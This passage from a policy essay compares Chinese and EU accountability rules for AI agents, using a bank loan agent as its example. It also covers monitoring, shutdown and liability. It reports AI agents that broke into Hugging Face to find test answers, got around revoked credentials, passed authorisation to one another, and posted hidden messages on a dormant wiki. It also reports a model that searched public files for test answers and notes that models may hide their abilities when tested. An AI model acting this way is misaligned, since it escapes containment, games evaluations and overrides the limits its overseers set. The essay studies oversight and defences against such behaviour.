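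| Daily use: who watches | Bank monitors the credit model (2020 lending Measures, Art. 40); monitoring staff follow complaints (GB/T 45654-2025)‡ | Trained officer can override and stop the agent (AI Act, Arts. 14 and 26)† |
| Daily use: other safeguards | Loan cap and payout controls (2020 lending Measures, Arts. 6 and 27); user's authorisation (Agent Opinions, item 6)‡ | Applicant knows she is dealing with an AI (AI Act, Art. 50) |
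| Applicant objects | Explanation, and refusal of a decision made by software alone (PIPL, Art. 24) | Human intervention (GDPR, Art. 22); review (Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18); explanation (AI Act, Art. 86)† |
| Wrongful refusal | Applicant sues the bank (PIPL, Art. 69); regulators fine the bank and individuals (Art. 66) | Applicant sues the bank (GDPR, Art. 82); authorities fine it (GDPR, Art. 83; AI Act, Art. 99†) |
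| Unauthorised loan | Bank cannot enforce the loan (Civil Code); financial regulator summons its managers (Banking Supervision Law) | Bank cannot enforce the loan (national contract law) |

Nearly everything the nurse can use in the EU in December 2026 comes from data protection and consumer credit law. The only rule in the table that deals specifically with what an agent may do on a user's behalf is among the Chinese items marked as non-binding.

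### Where the two systems differ

The Chinese state can delay a launch, at least in practice, by refusing to complete a filing, while an EU bank mostly certifies itself and faces inspection later. Chinese officials may test the loan agent's language model before the public uses it, but the filing rules provide no comparable official test of the credit model, which decides whether the nurse gets the loan. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes the Chinese system too simply for this case, as tests against national standards before products reach the market, followed by random CAC inspections in critical sectors such as finance.

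The Chinese filing duties depend largely on whether the public uses the agent, while the EU's high-risk duties depend on whether it assesses people's creditworthiness. If the bank removed the credit model and let the agent only answer questions, the Chinese filing duties would stay much the same, because the public would still be using the service. The EU's high-risk duties would no longer apply, leaving little more than the duty to disclose that the agent is an AI. If the bank instead withdrew the agent from the public and gave the credit model to branch staff, the Generative AI Measures would not apply, and the algorithm filing requirement probably would not either. The EU's high-risk duties would remain, because software would still be assessing creditworthiness. The EU's trigger better fits the case of someone refused a loan, since it makes little difference to her whether the software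 was in a public app or used by branch staff.

The two systems also assign different people to the agent. In China, the regulator has the name of an employee it can question, but she may not have the power to stop a payout. The EU requires the credit officer to have that power, but no authority has to know her name, and in practice she answers to her employer. A bank operating in both places could appoint one person to both roles, though neither system requires it. A regulator investigating the nurse's case would surely prefer to question someone who could have prevented the mistake.

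Published comparisons disagree about how far China's rules protect individuals. *EADC* (2026), a test of whether language models comply with Chinese and EU law, finds that Chinese regulation puts considerable emphasis on national security, public interests and public order, and also addresses transparency and discrimination. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, are harsher, rating individual recourse as strongest in the EU and "subordinated" in China. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes China as balancing individual rights, economic interests and national security.

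The loan example suggests that the assessments partly describe different bodies of law. The Chinese filing and content rules give the nurse almost no basis for a claim, and their tests focus on the content the agent generates. Her claims come from the PIPL, which does protect individual interests and carries heavy penalties. But the right in Article 24 is vague, and consumers have rarely won algorithmic pricing cases under it, so the harsher assessment is probably closer to what she would experience.

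### What the two systems share

Both systems require the bank to assess risks before it launches the agent, and both require records. If the nurse disputes the loan, the records of her conversation will show whether she accepted it or only asked about the price. The bank controls most of this evidence under both systems, but if it refuses without good reason to produce the evidence, a Chinese court can presume that the nurse's account is true.

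Neither the Chinese nor the EU rules treat the agent as a legal person. The nurse cannot sue it and no regulator can fine it, so the bank cannot escape responsibility by showing that no employee chose to pay her. This matters more for a loan agent than for a chatbot, because the agent's acts look so much like a bank clerk's.

Darapaneni and colleagues find an even closer resemblance. They follow an invented medical system, MedScan AI, through several regimes and score each regime from 0 to 3 on how far its rules reach eight layers of an AI system, from source data to feedback. China and the EU receive the same score on seven of the eight. The exception is control of output, where China scores 3 and the EU 2, mainly because of China's labelling rules. Both score 1 for actions and 0 for agents, since Darapaneni and colleagues find no rule in either place on delegating authority to an agent.

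The scores are the authors' own reading and do not take into account the Agent Opinions, which do address a user's authorisation. But on the book's scale, voluntary guidance earns a regime only one point. The authors also point out that finance rules reach further than general AI rules, because regulators governed the lending decision before anyone automated it. The 2020 Chinese limits on payouts and the EU's consumer credit law support this.

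According to the paper, MedScan AI would comply with the AI Act if someone could stop it, but the Act doesn't address whether the system should have had the power to order a medical test at all. The same is true of the loan agent. Chinese lending rules cap how much it may lend to each person, but in both China and the EU, the bank largely decides whether the agent can pay out money without asking an employee.

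## Controlling more autonomous systems

Suppose the bank lets its loan agent change credit limits, chase late payments and buy reports from other companies' agents, as well as approve loans. The agent now makes 10,000 decisions a day, around the clock. The bank is still accountable for all of them, in China and in the EU, but it will find it harder to follow the agent's work and stop the agent in time. In 2026, even a leading AI developer lost control of agents it was testing.

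### What happened at OpenAI and with Kimi K3

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had left off the safeguards its released products carry so that it could measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the models off the internet, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents reached it anyway. Without being told to, they exchanged messages through an internal system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove most of the activity, but the released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

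In late May, an internal team noticed unapproved messages and internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

A much milder case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model was able to reach GitHub, a site for sharing code, during a test run by the American startup Frontier Security, not by Moonshot. The model downloaded the test's published files and searched them for answers, but attacked no one.

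Frontier had built the test environment with free software from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the network settings allowed the connection. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) misleadingly says the model "bypassed" the institute's testing sandbox. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier worked independently, and AISI said that users must configure the software themselves. Kimi K3 used a connection that its testers had left open, which is still a fault in an agent, but a far smaller one than breaking into another company.

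### Filing a system that keeps changing

An algorithm filing describes a system at the time the company submitted it. The provider has ten working days to report a change, and the bank's agent would make 140,000 decisions in those two weeks. A new tool or a higher spending limit could change the agent's behaviour more than a new algorithm would, but the filing mainly covers the algorithm, its data and the product.

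The best argument for filing is that the provider's identity doesn't go out of date so quickly. However fast the agent works, the regulator knows which company to call, and filing is a small burden for the company. But the person who answers may know nothing useful. OpenAI had early warnings internally, but they did not reach the people making decisions in July, and a name on a government form would not have changed that. A more useful filing for agents would list the accounts and tools each one can use and give contact details for someone on duty who can shut it down.

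### Assessment before launch

A security assessment can keep a harmful system from reaching the public, which neither a court nor a complaints channel can do. It also takes place while the company can still change the design cheaply. But assessments are less effective for systems that carry out longer tasks. An agent that does something harmful once in 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of completing a 100-action test without a fault. If it then takes 10,000 actions a day, it will do something harmful about ten times a day.

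A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Framework 3.0 warns that it may then hide its abilities, and O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that it may appear more cooperative than it is. Longer tests help with rare errors but do little about this problem if the model can still recognise them as tests.

In the OpenAI incident, the assessment itself caused the harm. OpenAI later found that its models tried to compromise infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A company needs to test a model without safeguards to measure what it can do, and with them to better predict how it will behave for customers. Testing without safeguards requires much stronger containment, which Chinese and EU rules on launching a product barely address.

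### Five reviewers and 10,000 decisions

The bank employs five reviewers, each working 480 minutes a day, so they have 2,400 minutes between them.

| Decisions a day | Time for each decision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1.4 seconds |

A reviewer with 2.4 minutes can compare a proposed credit limit with the customer's income and payment history, but with 14 seconds she can read only the customer's name and the amount. The bank would need 50 reviewers to restore the 2.4 minutes at 10,000 decisions a day. If they all work the same eight hours, two-thirds of the decisions will still arrive outside their shift and must either wait or take effect unreviewed.

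There is a good case for human review when decisions are few, serious and slow. A person may notice that a customer has just lost her job, or that an instruction makes no sense, even if no one has written a rule for it. For the bank's agent, the practical question is how to spend the 2,400 minutes.

The reviewers could check a random sample of 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions. If 100 of all the decisions are wrong, they should find about ten, assuming they recognise every error in the sample. That is enough to estimate the agent's error rate roughly, but the other 90 or so errors still reach customers. If the agent makes one disastrous decision a day, the sample will miss it nine days out of ten.

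Thresholds work better against errors that share a visible feature. The bank could send the reviewers the 1,000 riskiest decisions, such as large payments and irreversible actions. If the screening software picks out 80 of the 100 errors, the reviewers will see 80 instead of ten. But an agent, or a customer manipulating it, can get a €9,000 payment past a €3,000 threshold by splitting it into four, so the bank would also have to add up related payments.

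It could also approve classes of action in advance, such as "waive a late fee of up to €20, once a year, for a customer who normally pays on time". The reviewers could spend two hours a day on each of ten classes and still have half their time left for unusual cases. Advance approval is close to the arrangement envisaged in the Agent Opinions for decisions an agent makes with authorisation, and it lets people make judgements when they have time to think. Each class also needs a limit on the total, since 10,000 waivers of €20 would cost €200,000. The bank should still sample cases, because some will fit the wording of a class but be nothing like what the reviewers had in mind.

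Software can also monitor the agent, including by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that this offers much protection, because when a warning sign turns up across millions of runs, too few of the alerts are genuine to be useful. Suppose ten runs in a million are dangerous, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts, only nine of them genuine. At 2.4 minutes per alert, checking them would take the whole team's day.

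His arithmetic problem is real, but the incident supports it less than he thought. He relied on a conference talk of 5 August, and OpenAI later explained that its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight, and its summary gives no false-alarm rate. The monitors may therefore be able to detect this incident again but still not be good enough to run every day.

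### The overseer and the stop button

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, an overseer must be able to understand a system, override it and stop it. Unlike a reviewer, she does not have to judge each decision. At best, this power limits the damage from a failure nobody predicted, including one that no threshold or class covers. It also still works when the number of decisions grows, since one person can halt 10,000 decisions as easily as ten.

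Speed is a harder problem. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The bank's agent would make about 208 decisions in that time. That may be tolerable for credit limits, because the bank can restore the old ones, but 208 bad payment decisions could be expensive. An agent attacking a computer network can also do a lot in half an hour. OpenAI's stated goal is automatic shutdown for severe cases.

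With automatic shutdown, the overseer's job would change to deciding beforehand what triggers a stop, testing whether the stop works and deciding when the agent may restart. Article 14 does not require her to trigger each stop manually. A provider of a fast system could therefore comply, but only if it designed the safe state and the triggers before launch.

She also has to know that something is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* counts audits before deployment and investigations after incidents as parts of oversight, so models with less visible reasoning would also make it harder to find out what happened.

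Sometimes nobody at the company notices that an agent has left, so the overseer does not know to use the stop button. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German website for two months and left about 18,000 posts, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity.

### Liability after harm

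Liability is the only mechanism here that works without supervision. If the agent charges a customer for a loan she never took, she can sue regardless of how many reviewers the bank employed. Courts can also deal with harms that regulators did not think to list. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to find controls that officials do not know about.

A company's incentive to prevent failures depends on how often it pays for them. If each failure causes €1 million of harm but only one victim in ten can prove a claim, the company expects to pay €100,000 per failure, and a purely commercial owner would not spend €300,000 to prevent one. The incentive is even weaker when each victim loses little. An agent that overcharges 10,000 customers by €3 each takes €30,000, and almost nobody will sue for €3. A start-up with €100,000 in the bank cannot pay for a €10 million loss, whatever a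 court orders.

Autonomy also makes fault harder to judge. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions, a Chinese court would consider how autonomous the system was and what precautions the company took. The late-May warnings at OpenAI are the sort of evidence that would help a claimant prove fault. A company that had never looked for such behaviour would have no warnings on file, so courts would have to treat the failure to look as careless in itself to avoid rewarding companies for their ignorance.

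### Who would have answered for a system in testing

If the OpenAI incident had happened at a Chinese laboratory, the filing and assessment rules would probably not have applied to the internal model, because the Generative AI Measures exclude systems that the public cannot use. Without an algorithm filing, there would have been no named responsible person. The 2026 ethics measures cover research, however, and a project to test autonomous attacks would very likely need approval from the company's ethics committee, possibly followed by a review by outside experts. The regulator could ask what the committee and any outside experts had approved.

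The Cybersecurity Law would matter more. It forbids intrusion into other people's networks and requires network operators to prepare for and report security incidents. The company would therefore have to answer to the authorities, and could owe the victim damages if it had been careless. Engineers who intended a contained test would probably not be guilty of hacking, because they did not intend to break into another network. It is uncertain how Chinese officials would apply rules written for human intruders to an agent that nobody directed.

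In the EU, the dispute is about Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that the Commission thinks internal use "might" count as placing a model on the market and will decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

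Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether this incident must be reported. Küsters thinks it probably falls outside the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty applies to models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, its involvement is a good reason to favour reporting, since a provider should not escape the duty by running a released model alongside an unreleased one. This argument would not apply to an incident caused entirely by an internal model.

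The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is vague. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to report "without undue delay" and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a different incident, and that the Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

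Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the Commission's AI Office nevertheless sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the office's other powers, including access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and fines. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or recall a model, although a technology lawyer told MLex that fines are the most the office can impose.

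The Article 14 overseer would have had no role, because the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and a research model under test is not a recruitment or credit system. OpenAI would be accountable as a company, but EU law would not have required it to give any particular person the power to stop the run.

Nobody suffered a loss when Kimi K3 read public files, so neither system would clearly have required a report. Moonshot is responsible for the service it offers the Chinese public, but Frontier chose the network settings. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, dates the model's release to 16 July, so the research exemption would not have protected Moonshot if the published model had later caused harm.

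### Models used inside a company before release

A rule that starts at release leaves out a period when a model may be at its most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that developers are usually the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards. American state laws have a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois require reports of "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories require actual injury, death or very large losses. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the Hugging Face intrusion probably did not meet every part of that test.

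Requiring a report on every failed experiment would also cause problems. Trivial cases would overwhelm officials, and companies might test less if only tests could produce something to report. Arnold and Llerena would therefore pair periodic reports on internal models with minimum testing standards, so that companies gain nothing by avoiding tests. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports. Küsters prefers the aviation model, in which independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as scheduled ones.

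Chinese ethics review partly closes this gap, because it begins before release and continues afterwards. But the review committee belongs to the company, and follow-up reviews happen only every six or 12 months, while an agent can get out of its test environment in days.

### Downloadable models that other people change

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy of the numbers that make it work and can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. The original developer cannot recall the copy or see what it is doing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's warning that defenders have only a short time before today's leading cyber capabilities may become available without the same safeguards.

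A company that modifies such a model and offers it to the Chinese public becomes a provider and must comply with the Generative AI Measures, but a person who runs it privately does not have to. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing a model's refusals normally takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who made the model dangerous may therefore have none of a model provider's duties, although ordinary criminal law still applies to what they do with it.

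The rules can instead apply to more careful people. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academics who publish models and code with their papers may come under the AI Act despite its research exemption. These academics are easy to identify because their names are on the papers.

Open models also help defenders. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyse the July intrusion because more tightly restricted American models were less useful. A ban on downloadable models would have made that tool unavailable. A narrower rule could require the original developer to test how easily others can remove the safeguards. It could also hold whoever removes them accountable for foreseeable harm, though enforcing this would depend on identifying that person.

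### Chains of agents from several providers

The bank's agent buys a credit report from a second company's agent, which asks a third company's agent to check an address. The third agent confuses two people, so the second lowers the customer's score and the bank's agent cancels the customer's credit. Each company can show that its own agent acted reasonably on the information it received.

A Chinese court could divide the loss between the companies, as it can between a driver and a carmaker. The customer would still have to identify the companies and show that each was at fault, unless a special rule applies. The bank is the obvious defendant because it made the decision and chose its suppliers. A sensible rule would let her claim the full loss from the bank and let the bank recover the other companies' shares from them, but neither the Agent Opinions nor the AI Act contains such a rule for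 chains of agents.

Reporting rules also focus on single events. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk systems, covers malfunctions that lead to serious harm "directly or indirectly", which might include a malfunction early in a chain of events. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* argues that harm that builds up over many small tasks would still not be clearly reportable. It gives the example of a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless.

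Agents can also pass on permission that they never had. One OpenAI agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Those agents came from one company, which could examine all the records. If agents come from three companies, an investigator might need three sets of logs from three countries. Even if each handover preserves the user's limits 99% of the time, a chain of 20 handovers will preserve them only about 82% of the time.

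### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator had little control over what happened but was the nearest person, and blaming her protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish drew on accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

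The bank's reviewers could easily end up in this position. Each reviewer approves 2,000 decisions a day, at 14 seconds per decision. When a decision ruins a customer, the record will show that a reviewer approved it, and the bank can say that a trained employee checked it. Drivers whose assistance systems switch off just before a crash are in a similar position.

Supporters of strict accountability can answer that companies should still be held accountable even if this argument rules out blaming their employees. The bank chose the agent, set its permissions and decided to hire five reviewers instead of 50. If it must pay for every wrongful decision regardless of who clicked "approve", it has a reason to slow the agent down or narrow its powers. On this view, the pending Chinese rule that would make carmakers answer for a self-driving car's traffic violations is well designed, because the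 carmaker is the party that can change the software.

However, if nobody knows how to make an agent reliably obey its limits, a fine only makes the agent more expensive to run. The company may withdraw the product, which is also a form of control, or keep it and treat the fines as a business cost. OpenAI's conduct is ambiguous evidence. It paused some training after the incident, and in late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. No regulator had fined it before it did this, so public embarrassment and its own alarm may have mattered more than the law.

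Chinese law leaves room for both outcomes. Most duties belong to the company, but regulators can also penalise individuals, and the filing system gives them a named person who is easy to blame. A fair rule would hold the company responsible regardless of what its employees could have done, and punish an employee only if she had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm and failed to use them. Under this test, the two developers of Alien Chat could still be punished if the first court was right about the instructions they wrote, but a reviewer who had only 14 seconds to decide could not.

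### Identities, logs, permissions and tested shutdown

Several proposals aim to make control effective enough that accountability falls on the right party. Qingzhou Radio and Television's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) reports that Framework 3.0 recommends a unique identity and credentials for each agent, task-dependent permissions, and mandatory human approval at key points. However, an identity is reliable only if its credentials are protected. The OpenAI agents used other people's credentials they had found exposed online, so a simple check would have identified the wrong account holder.

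Logs could record what the agent proposed, what evidence appeared on the reviewer's screen and how long she had, which would help to distinguish a careless reviewer from one who had no chance to catch the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked for and what their agents did. Full publication would expose customers' data and perhaps security weaknesses, so giving an investigator confidential access is more realistic. Either way, the logs must be stored where the agent cannot edit them.

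With graded permissions, the bank would start the agent on small, reversible actions and widen its powers as it built up a good record, as many employers do with new staff. The record has to be long, because even after 3,000 payments without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. An agent that handles €50 refunds well may also still handle €50,000 loans badly, particularly if the model can detect tests. Each new permission should therefore have its own trial period.

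Shutdown is the easiest of these controls to promise. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that US Congress members Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, citing the incident. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes a kill switch as an option to suspend or shut down models when they pose severe risks. Neither a kill switch nor a recall works on a copy that someone else has downloaded.

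It also has to stop everything the agent has started. By 8 July OpenAI had revoked its agents' credentials and rebuilt the internal system they had misused, but that same day the agents found another way to the internet. To test a halt properly, someone would order one on a day the engineers did not choose, time it, and check that the agent's passwords no longer worked, that the agents it had called on had stopped too, and that customers could still reach a person. The bank could run this drill every few months without any change to Chinese or EU rules.
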